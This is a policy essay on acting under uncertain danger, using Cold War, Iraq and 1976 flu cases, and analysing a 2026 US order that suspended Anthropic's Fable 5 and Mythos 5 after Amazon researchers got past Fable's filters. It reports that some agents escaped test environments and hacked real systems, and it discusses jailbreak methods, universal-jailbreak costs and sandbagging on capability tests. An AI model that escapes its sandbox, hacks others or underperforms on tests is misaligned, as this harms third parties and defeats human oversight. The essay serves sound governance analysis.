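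The rule leads to acting at once, although restricting and then testing had a lower expected loss when the official put the probability of danger at 14%. It would lead to restricting and then testing only if the test caught more than 90% of real dangers. Because the rule doesn't use probabilities, it would still lead to acting at once if the probability of danger were one in a million.

A milder version of the rule considers only the probabilities that serious people defend. Suppose experts' estimates range from 2% to 20%, and a real danger has a 30% chance of striking before the test result arrives. At either end of that range, restricting and then testing is at most 0.15 units worse than the best response. Unrestricted testing can be 0.32 units worse, acting at once 0.79, and doing nothing 1.36. Experts who disagree about the probability could therefore still agree on the restriction. This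 seems a much better use of the rule, although someone still has to decide whose estimates are serious.

### The Soviet missile alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge of the satellites' command centre south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. At the time, Soviet leaders feared that a coming NATO exercise was cover for an invasion.

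Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that he expected any American attack to be massive and decided that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. A report of five launches was much more likely to come from a malfunction than from a real first strike. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) adds that his crew found no fault in the equipment, but the satellite's pictures didn't confirm the launches. Petrov also knew that the system was new and that false alarms happened. But he also described having "a funny feeling" in his gut, according to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Peace Magazine, 2000).

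Petrov also had some independent evidence. According to Physics Today, ground-based radar, which would have detected incoming missiles a few minutes later, showed nothing unusual. The radar was probably better evidence than all five satellite reports, because those reports seem to have had a single cause. Forden and colleagues think high clouds near an American missile base reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors, and that different clouds set off the successive warnings. If so, Petrov would have learned almost nothing new from a sixth report.

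The satellites' false alarm wasn't a deliberate exaggeration, but the people responsible for the system had a motive to hide its faults. Petrov believed that investigators tried to make him a scapegoat because they didn't want to admit that the military had rushed the system into service. The official commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the American missile fields from a second angle.

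Podvig thinks the many accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war exaggerate the danger, because the alarm had apparently already reached the General Staff automatically, and officers there would probably have recognised it as false. If they hadn't, Soviet leaders would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which would have made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. They would then have waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before giving that order.

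Years before anyone had to judge this alarm, Soviet planners had made it less risky to wait by designing their forces to retaliate after absorbing an attack. In one Soviet document that Podvig cites, the assumption was that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A hospital that can treat patients without its computer network can likewise take longer to find out whether a threat to the network is real.

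### The intelligence on Iraqi weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons, and had stockpiled 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. The United States and its allies invaded the following March, and investigators couldn't confirm any of these claims. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements.

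The agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991, and Saddam Hussein had obstructed international inspectors for years afterwards. The WMD Commission therefore thought it reasonable for analysts to begin by suspecting that Iraq still had hidden weapons. But over time analysts came to presume that Iraq had them, and in effect required evidence that it did *not*.

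For example, in 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were more likely for rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story.

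Iraq would have said the same thing whether or not it was hiding a nuclear programme, so its statement was little evidence either way. The analysts treated it as a sign of guilt, which left Iraq with almost nothing it could say in its own favour. They also relied on the agencies' agreement that the tubes *could* work in centrifuges, though this didn't show why Iraq wanted them.

The analysts had some support from experts. The Army's specialists in conventional weapons judged that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident. But the State Department's intelligence bureau sided with the Department of Energy, and the International Atomic Energy Agency also thought the tubes weren't directly suited to centrifuges. With so many specialists disagreeing, the tubes should not have counted as "compelling evidence".

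Nearly all the information about mobile biological weapons facilities came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The president's daily briefings repeated such claims so often that a few sources looked like many. Some intelligence officers had serious doubts about Curveball, but nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell about them before he presented the American case to the United Nations in February 2003.

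It is harder to establish how much political interests mattered. The analysts told the WMD Commission that political pressure hadn't changed their judgements. The commission accepted this, but found that their working environment didn't encourage scepticism. It also thought the daily briefings seemed to be "selling" intelligence to keep their readers interested. But it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that this left open whether the White House had pushed the agencies too hard. If it had, the advice that policymakers should push them harder in future could make things worse.

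United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, and a few more months of inspections could have tested the weapons claims before an invasion. The agencies themselves estimated that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before 2007 to 2009, so there was little chance of a nuclear attack during those months. That argument was weaker for chemical and biological weapons, which the agencies believed Iraq already had. Inspectors might also have missed something, as they had before. But an invasion can't be undone, so option value strongly favoured continuing the inspections.

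### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In early 1976, an army recruit at Fort Dix in New Jersey died after catching a flu virus that resembled the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic. The virus made thirteen men ill and may have infected up to 500. By March, investigators had found no human-to-human spread anywhere else in the world.

*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructed what happened next, at the request of a later health secretary, Joseph Califano. Most of the experts who advised the government privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but they didn't discuss these figures. David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, then wrote a memo to his superiors warning of a "strong possibility". Two days after he finished it, the health secretary, David Mathews, told the White House budget director that the virus was projected to kill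 a million Americans that year. No new evidence had arrived in between. Mathews had also failed to separate the chance that the virus would spread from the chance that it would be as deadly as in 1918.

Neustadt and Fineberg don't think party politics drove the decision, but many people involved had other interests. Several experts saw a chance to show the value of preventive medicine. Officials feared being blamed if a pandemic came and they had done nothing. One of President Ford's advisers called Sencer's memo "a gun to our head" because it would leak if Ford rejected it.

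Ford looked for independent advice. He met a group of scientists, asked for objections, and offered to hear doubts in private, but nobody spoke up. One of the scientists later regretted not telling him to wait until the threat was clearly real. The group's agreement was much weaker evidence than it looked, because Sencer and other officials had helped choose the guests and hadn't invited Russell Alexander, the adviser who had pressed hardest for a pause.

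On 24 March, Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the country. Vaccinations began on 1 October. Officials suspended them on 16 December because of evidence linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often causes paralysis and is occasionally fatal. By then more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and the pandemic never came.

One of the inquiry's main findings was that officials had decided "more than had to be decided". Manufacturers grew the vaccine in eggs and needed an order within about two weeks. Sencer's memo applied the same deadline to the decision to vaccinate, which could have waited months. Alexander had asked what evidence would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered. In *Reflections*, the book's final chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have made vaccination depend on a trigger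 that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

Sencer's staff had a serious objection to stockpiling. The vaccine took two weeks to work, and they thought air travellers could spread the virus faster than clinics could respond. Sceptics later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried out the vaccinations within two months of the virus reappearing, but that might have been too late for many people. Waiting for a trigger would have meant accepting some extra deaths if a pandemic came, in return for sparing people the side effects if it didn't. Given the experts' odds, this looks like a good trade, although that is easier to say in hindsight. Waiting would not have saved much money, because the vaccine accounted for about $100 million of Sencer's $134 million estimate.

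*Reflections* also reports the view of Reuel Stallones, another adviser, that public health would suffer avoidable harm only if a pandemic came and there was no vaccination programme. On this view, a false alarm does no harm, so the action threshold is zero and any chance of a pandemic justifies vaccinating everyone. But Guillain-Barré syndrome showed that a false alarm could do real harm.

### Where AI differs

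Events would soon have shown whether the 1983 missile alarm and the 1976 pandemic alarm were right, because people would have noticed missile strikes or a pandemic. Events may never settle a claim about an AI model, especially if the developer withholds the model. An official who restricts a model "until we know more" therefore needs to say which test will end the restriction, and when.

Clouds and viruses also don't try to deceive investigators, whereas Saddam's government did and an AI model might. An official who knows this could repeat the mistake over the aluminium tubes by concluding that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous abilities must be sandbagging. No result could then count in the model's favour. A low score may be weak evidence that a model is harmless, but it is evidence of danger only if dangerous models get low scores more often than harmless ones do. Officials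 can guard against this mistake by writing down before the test which results would lower their estimate of the danger, and by how much.

Developers can usually suspend a model on their own servers and restore it later, whereas the 1976 vaccinations and the 2003 invasion could not be undone. Temporary restrictions are therefore more attractive for AI than they were in those cases, unless the model's weights are already public.

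New models also appear every few months, so officials may face this kind of decision many times. The harm from false alarms will add up, and people may stop taking warnings seriously. But officials can track how often warnings prove true, which would help replace the made-up rates in these examples with real ones. To do that, they would also need to follow up on the warnings they didn't act on.

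## Acting within hours: the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted an AI model about a day after hearing a warning about it. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's new model, Fable 5. The next afternoon the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. By that night none of Anthropic's customers could use either model.

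Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters meant to block dangerous requests, along with many harmless ones about computer security. Those filters were the main safeguard keeping the public from using the kind of abilities that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April.

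### From a phone call to a shutdown

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the warning reached the government. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak first. Jassy then mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Bessent. He told Bessent that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other developers' models. This account comes from two unnamed people familiar with Amazon. Politico quoted a source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

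Accounts of the next day also differ. The times below come mainly from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

| Washington time, 12 June | What happened | Where accounts differ |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to one official | A source familiar with Anthropic said the ultimatum came without any earlier warning |
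| 1 pm | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source | The government's side says Anthropic could also have fixed the jailbreak |
| 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrived, according to Anthropic | Axios puts it at about 5:30 |
| By about 10 pm | Anthropic had taken the models offline | – |

The 90-minute deadline therefore applied to an informal demand, not to the order. It passed at about 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the letter came. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic complied within five hours.

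In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order had no end date; News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the words "until further notice". The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States because American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreign national as exporting it to that person's country. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it blocked everyone's access to both models.

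Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to the Reuters story *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026). He gave no evidence for this, and Anthropic says the letter contained no specific details.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to be made available again to a list of approved organisations, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back online the next day.

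### Two accounts of a refusal

David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, gave the administration's side in a post on X on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner had reported the jailbreak, that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. His account was at least partly second-hand. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) quotes the start of the post, where Sacks said he had talked to people inside and outside government and was giving "what I believe to be true".

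Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had uncovered a few minor flaws that were already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It didn't deny keeping Fable online after officials asked it to take the model down.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In both, Anthropic decided the problem was minor and left the model running. Nobody could have built and tested a proper fix in 90 minutes, so by Friday afternoon the government was in effect demanding that Anthropic withdraw the model. The charge that Anthropic was careless depends more on how long it had known about the problem. It is weak if Anthropic had the report for only a few hours, but Kahn (2026) notes in *‘Fix this code’* that it is unclear when Amazon first contacted the company.

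Outsiders have better evidence about how serious the jailbreak was. Amazon's researchers reworded a request that Fable had refused, and the model then found flaws in code with known vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised the government on cybersecurity. She concluded that Fable had done ordinary defensive work and that the government's response was out of proportion. According to GeekWire, Andrew Morris of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence was among the experts who questioned the finding's severity.

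Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Anthropic also disclosed that Fable had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a fact its first statement had left out. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration, so the omission probably didn't hide a serious danger. But it is a reason not to assume that a developer's statement on the day of an emergency is complete.

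Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported the much more serious claim that the workaround opened the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Supporting that claim would require evidence of Fable doing something only a Mythos-class model can do, such as combining several unknown flaws into a complete attack, and nobody has shown this publicly.

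| Claim | Who made it | What supports it in public |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could get past one of Fable's filters | Amazon and the government; Anthropic agrees | Moussouris read the report |
| This opened Mythos's full hacking abilities | Fox Business, on the administration's case | Nothing |
| Other public models could do the same work | Anthropic | Anthropic's own tests, and the opinions of outside experts |
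| Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable | Sacks | Anthropic left Fable online until the order |
| A China-linked group had access to Mythos | One unnamed source | Nothing |
| The government had approved Fable's release | A person close to Anthropic | Nothing; another source says only that officials didn't object |

### Suspicions about China

Citing one unnamed person, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti couldn't establish which group it was or how the White House had heard about it. A day later, Fortune changed the claim in retelling it, saying the government suspected the group of having used Amazon's jailbreak. Anthropic said that the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos when the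 two discussed the jailbreak.

Security officials were worried about access before Amazon's report. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, say that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos. Officials approved the list, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. News reports suggested it was SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

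This would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, even though Amazon's jailbreak didn't involve it, and why Lutnick wrote about foreign military intelligence. It would also explain why Mythos 5 came back first, and only for approved organisations. But if the real worry was who had Mythos, repairing Fable's filters would not have addressed it. Officials may well have had both worries. If so, they needed evidence for each.

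In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he referred questions about it to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment fits poorly with the order, but only Anthropic has reported it.

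### What Amazon's warning was worth

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amazon could therefore lose money if its warning got Anthropic's best product banned. The warning looks like a costly signal if Jassy foresaw the export controls, but Herrera and Nolan say it is unclear whether he did. The warning was also less voluntary if officials had asked for Amazon's opinion.

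Amazon also develops its own AI models, so it could gain from a competitor's trouble. That motive seems unlikely because Amazon had a large stake in Anthropic and Jassy said he was also worried about other companies' models.

Amazon's motives didn't matter much. Everyone agreed that its researchers had got past the filter, and the dispute was about what they had obtained. An official could find that out by having an expert read the report, whether or not Amazon was trustworthy.

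Axios reported that at least five other companies had also called officials. Their calls added much to the evidence only if each company had found its own way past the filters. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak, which suggests that the other companies were passing on Amazon's finding, but their reports aren't public.

### The case for the order

Anthropic had spent two months telling governments that a model like this was too dangerous to sell to everyone, but then sold one to the public with filters. When researchers bypass such a filter within days of release, an official has reason to worry about undiscovered flaws as well as the one they found.

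Britain's AISI had already provided better evidence for that worry than Amazon did. CNAS, a Washington think tank, writes in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that Anthropic disclosed AISI's results in its report on Fable. AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and within days extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic maintains that no tester found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

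Officials also couldn't tell on Friday how much Amazon's method made possible. The only detailed reassurance came from Anthropic, which would lose money from a shutdown. A suspension is easy to reverse, but an attacker who used Fable over the weekend could keep any flaws it found. Officials had first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily, and Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

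### The case against it

Suspending a model prevents little harm if attackers can use other models instead. If 95% of the harm would happen anyway, the threshold for acting rises from 9% in the earlier examples to 67%. So if Anthropic was right that the jailbreak gave people nothing they couldn't get from GPT-5.5, suspending Fable over it was a mistake, even if people were misusing the model.

Kahn describes an open letter in which about 100 security professionals made a similar argument. They wrote that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that taking them away from defenders was dangerous. Anthropic disagrees with the first point, since it says Mythos 5 is better at these tasks than any other model. But the case against the order requires only the weaker claim that this *jailbreak* gave attackers nothing new.

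The government's statements about other models were hard to reconcile. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, recalls in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that Sacks had earlier judged GPT-5.5 to be about as capable as Mythos and had praised OpenAI for making it widely available. After the order, an administration official told Axios that no other model was a national security threat, because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

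The restriction was also poorly matched to the danger. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would have left Fable open to every American attacker while shutting out allied governments and some of Anthropic's own engineers. Mythos 5 was already limited to chosen organisations, so suspending it took a tool away from defenders without fixing the weakness Amazon had found.

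Allies lost access and had no say in the decision. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and how the EU lost it days later. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that a presidential memorandum that month had directed security agencies to make sure no company could disable an AI system that American forces depend on. The government then made Anthropic cut off American allies in much the same way. The order has ended, but it did lasting harm by giving foreign customers a reason to prefer models that Washington can't switch off, including Chinese ones.

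Suspending Fable for a few days seems defensible, because officials couldn't yet know what the jailbreak unlocked. Keeping it offline for more than two weeks is much harder to defend. Someone could have run the code from Amazon's report through GPT-5.5 and a few other models in a day. Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the two sides reached an impasse on Tuesday. Evidence that a partner was leaking access might have justified including Mythos 5 in the order, but the government hasn't published any.

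### What the new filter proves

Before Fable returned, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. This fix is almost no evidence about how dangerous the jailbreak was. A company whose main product is offline will change whatever the government wants, whether or not the change makes anyone safer. Anthropic would therefore have been about as likely to train the classifier if the jailbreak had been harmless, which means the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

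It does show that Anthropic could block the method, which Moussouris had thought nobody could meaningfully do. She was more accurate in predicting that any attempt to block it would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic admits that the new classifier interrupts more harmless coding and debugging. If the classifier lets through 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting past it at least once. Anthropic says that whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

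The government's decision to lift the controls isn't good evidence that the danger had passed, either. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Lutnick reportedly noted in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity. The government might have lifted the controls because of those promises, the new filter, or both.

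On 29 July, the nonprofit FAR.AI published an independent comparison of four models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers ran the same automated attacks on each model and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. They found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a universal jailbreak cost less than $300. The comparison came after the repair, so it can't settle how strong Fable's filters were in June. It does show that fixing one model gains an official little if attackers can switch to another that is much easier to break, although a jailbroken model is only as useful to them as its abilities allow.

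### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

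The agencies' deadline was 1 August, so Anthropic had no finished procedure to follow when it released Fable. But it had let the government help test Fable's safeguards beforehand.

The executive order also states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing requirement for new models. Lutnick didn't violate this, because he relied on export laws instead. But Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order's pathway. After hearing that, a developer would be unwise to treat the pathway as voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, while saying that this shouldn't become the long-term default.

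Export law may not be a reliable basis for such orders. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules Lutnick used cover a "release" of technology, which usually means handing over something like source code. A Fable user sees only the model's answers. The Commerce Department could reply that a foreign rival might use millions of answers to train a copy. But the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on similar grounds. This matters even to people who want the government to have emergency powers, because a court might strike down an improvised order during a real emergency.

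### What an emergency power should require

An official who has hours to act can't wait for proof, so the procedure has to protect against mistakes. Five requirements would have helped in June.

The government should state in advance what would trigger an order. CNAS proposes a standing process in which CAISI and the NSA receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on other developers' models and grade their severity. Anthropic has proposed grading a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

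Officials should look at added ability first and go no further if it is zero, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is harmless however easy or widely known it is. Averaging these grades could make such a jailbreak look worrying. For example, if Amazon's jailbreak scored 0 out of 10 for added ability, 2 for breadth, and 9 for each of the other two, its average would be 5.

The developer should also see the evidence, in confidence if necessary. Governments sometimes have to protect a source, but Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, so officials would have revealed little by confirming that the jailbreak was the problem. Anthropic could then have responded to the actual accusation. If the government had secret evidence about China, it could at least have told Anthropic which customer or account to investigate.

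A proportionate order would cover only the model and abilities in question. Fable already sent some blocked requests to an older model, so officials could have asked Anthropic to do the same with every request involving software security while they studied the report. That would have inconvenienced programmers but left Fable available for everything else. A full suspension would have been the next step if Anthropic couldn't make that change quickly.

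With an expiry date, officials would have to act to keep the model offline, whereas under an order that lasts until further notice it stays offline if they do nothing. An order that lapsed after 72 hours would have ended on Monday 15 June, when Anthropic's staff were meeting Commerce officials. To renew it, Lutnick would have had to put in writing what the government had learned. An order might lapse while a real threat continues, but officials would only need to sign a renewal and give a reason to prevent that.

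Finally, somebody other than the official who gave the order should review it afterwards. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for ending it, and asked whether other models had the same ability. Their questions, in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office, would make a good standard list for such reviews. Kessler said the order hadn't needed the sign-off from other departments that an ordinary export licence gets. Skipping that sign-off is reasonable when officials have only hours, but it makes a later review more important.

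Ball points out that judging a jailbreak is technical work, and that senior officials had little time, little expertise and existing grievances against the company. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University proposes that the government assess each company's most capable models about every three months, whether or not a release is coming. Officials would then already know roughly what a model can do when somebody reports that its filters have failed.

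### Europe's slower powers

The EU has gone further towards a written procedure. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the AI Act, the Commission must give reasons for such measures and normally let the developer respond first. In an emergency it can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. These rules cover the evidence and the review better than Lutnick's letter did, but they don't make the measures expire automatically.

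So far the Commission has moved slowly. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The investigation of OpenAI would begin about five months after the Hugging Face attack. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the EU's procedure doesn't cover the incidents that most resemble a loss of control.

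### If the system itself is the emergency

Lutnick's order worked quickly because the models ran on computers that Anthropic and its partners controlled, and because Anthropic obeyed. Blocking customers wouldn't have stopped agents that had broken into other companies' machines or copied themselves elsewhere. Officials might not even know which company to contact, since OpenAI didn't realise at first that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

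An emergency plan for loss of control therefore can't rely on an order addressed to a named developer. It needs observable triggers, such as an unexplained transfer of data out of a laboratory, and contacts at the companies that run the networks and data centres an escaped system would use. Chatham House lists monitoring, information-sharing, technical "kill switches" and emergency channels between governments among the measures countries should agree on. It warns that cutting allies off from advanced models weakens the cooperation such a plan would depend on.

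AISI faced a smaller version of this problem in July, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers and found that agents in a test had acted against real people and organisations. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes what it found and the changes it was making. The US government has published no comparable account of its June order.
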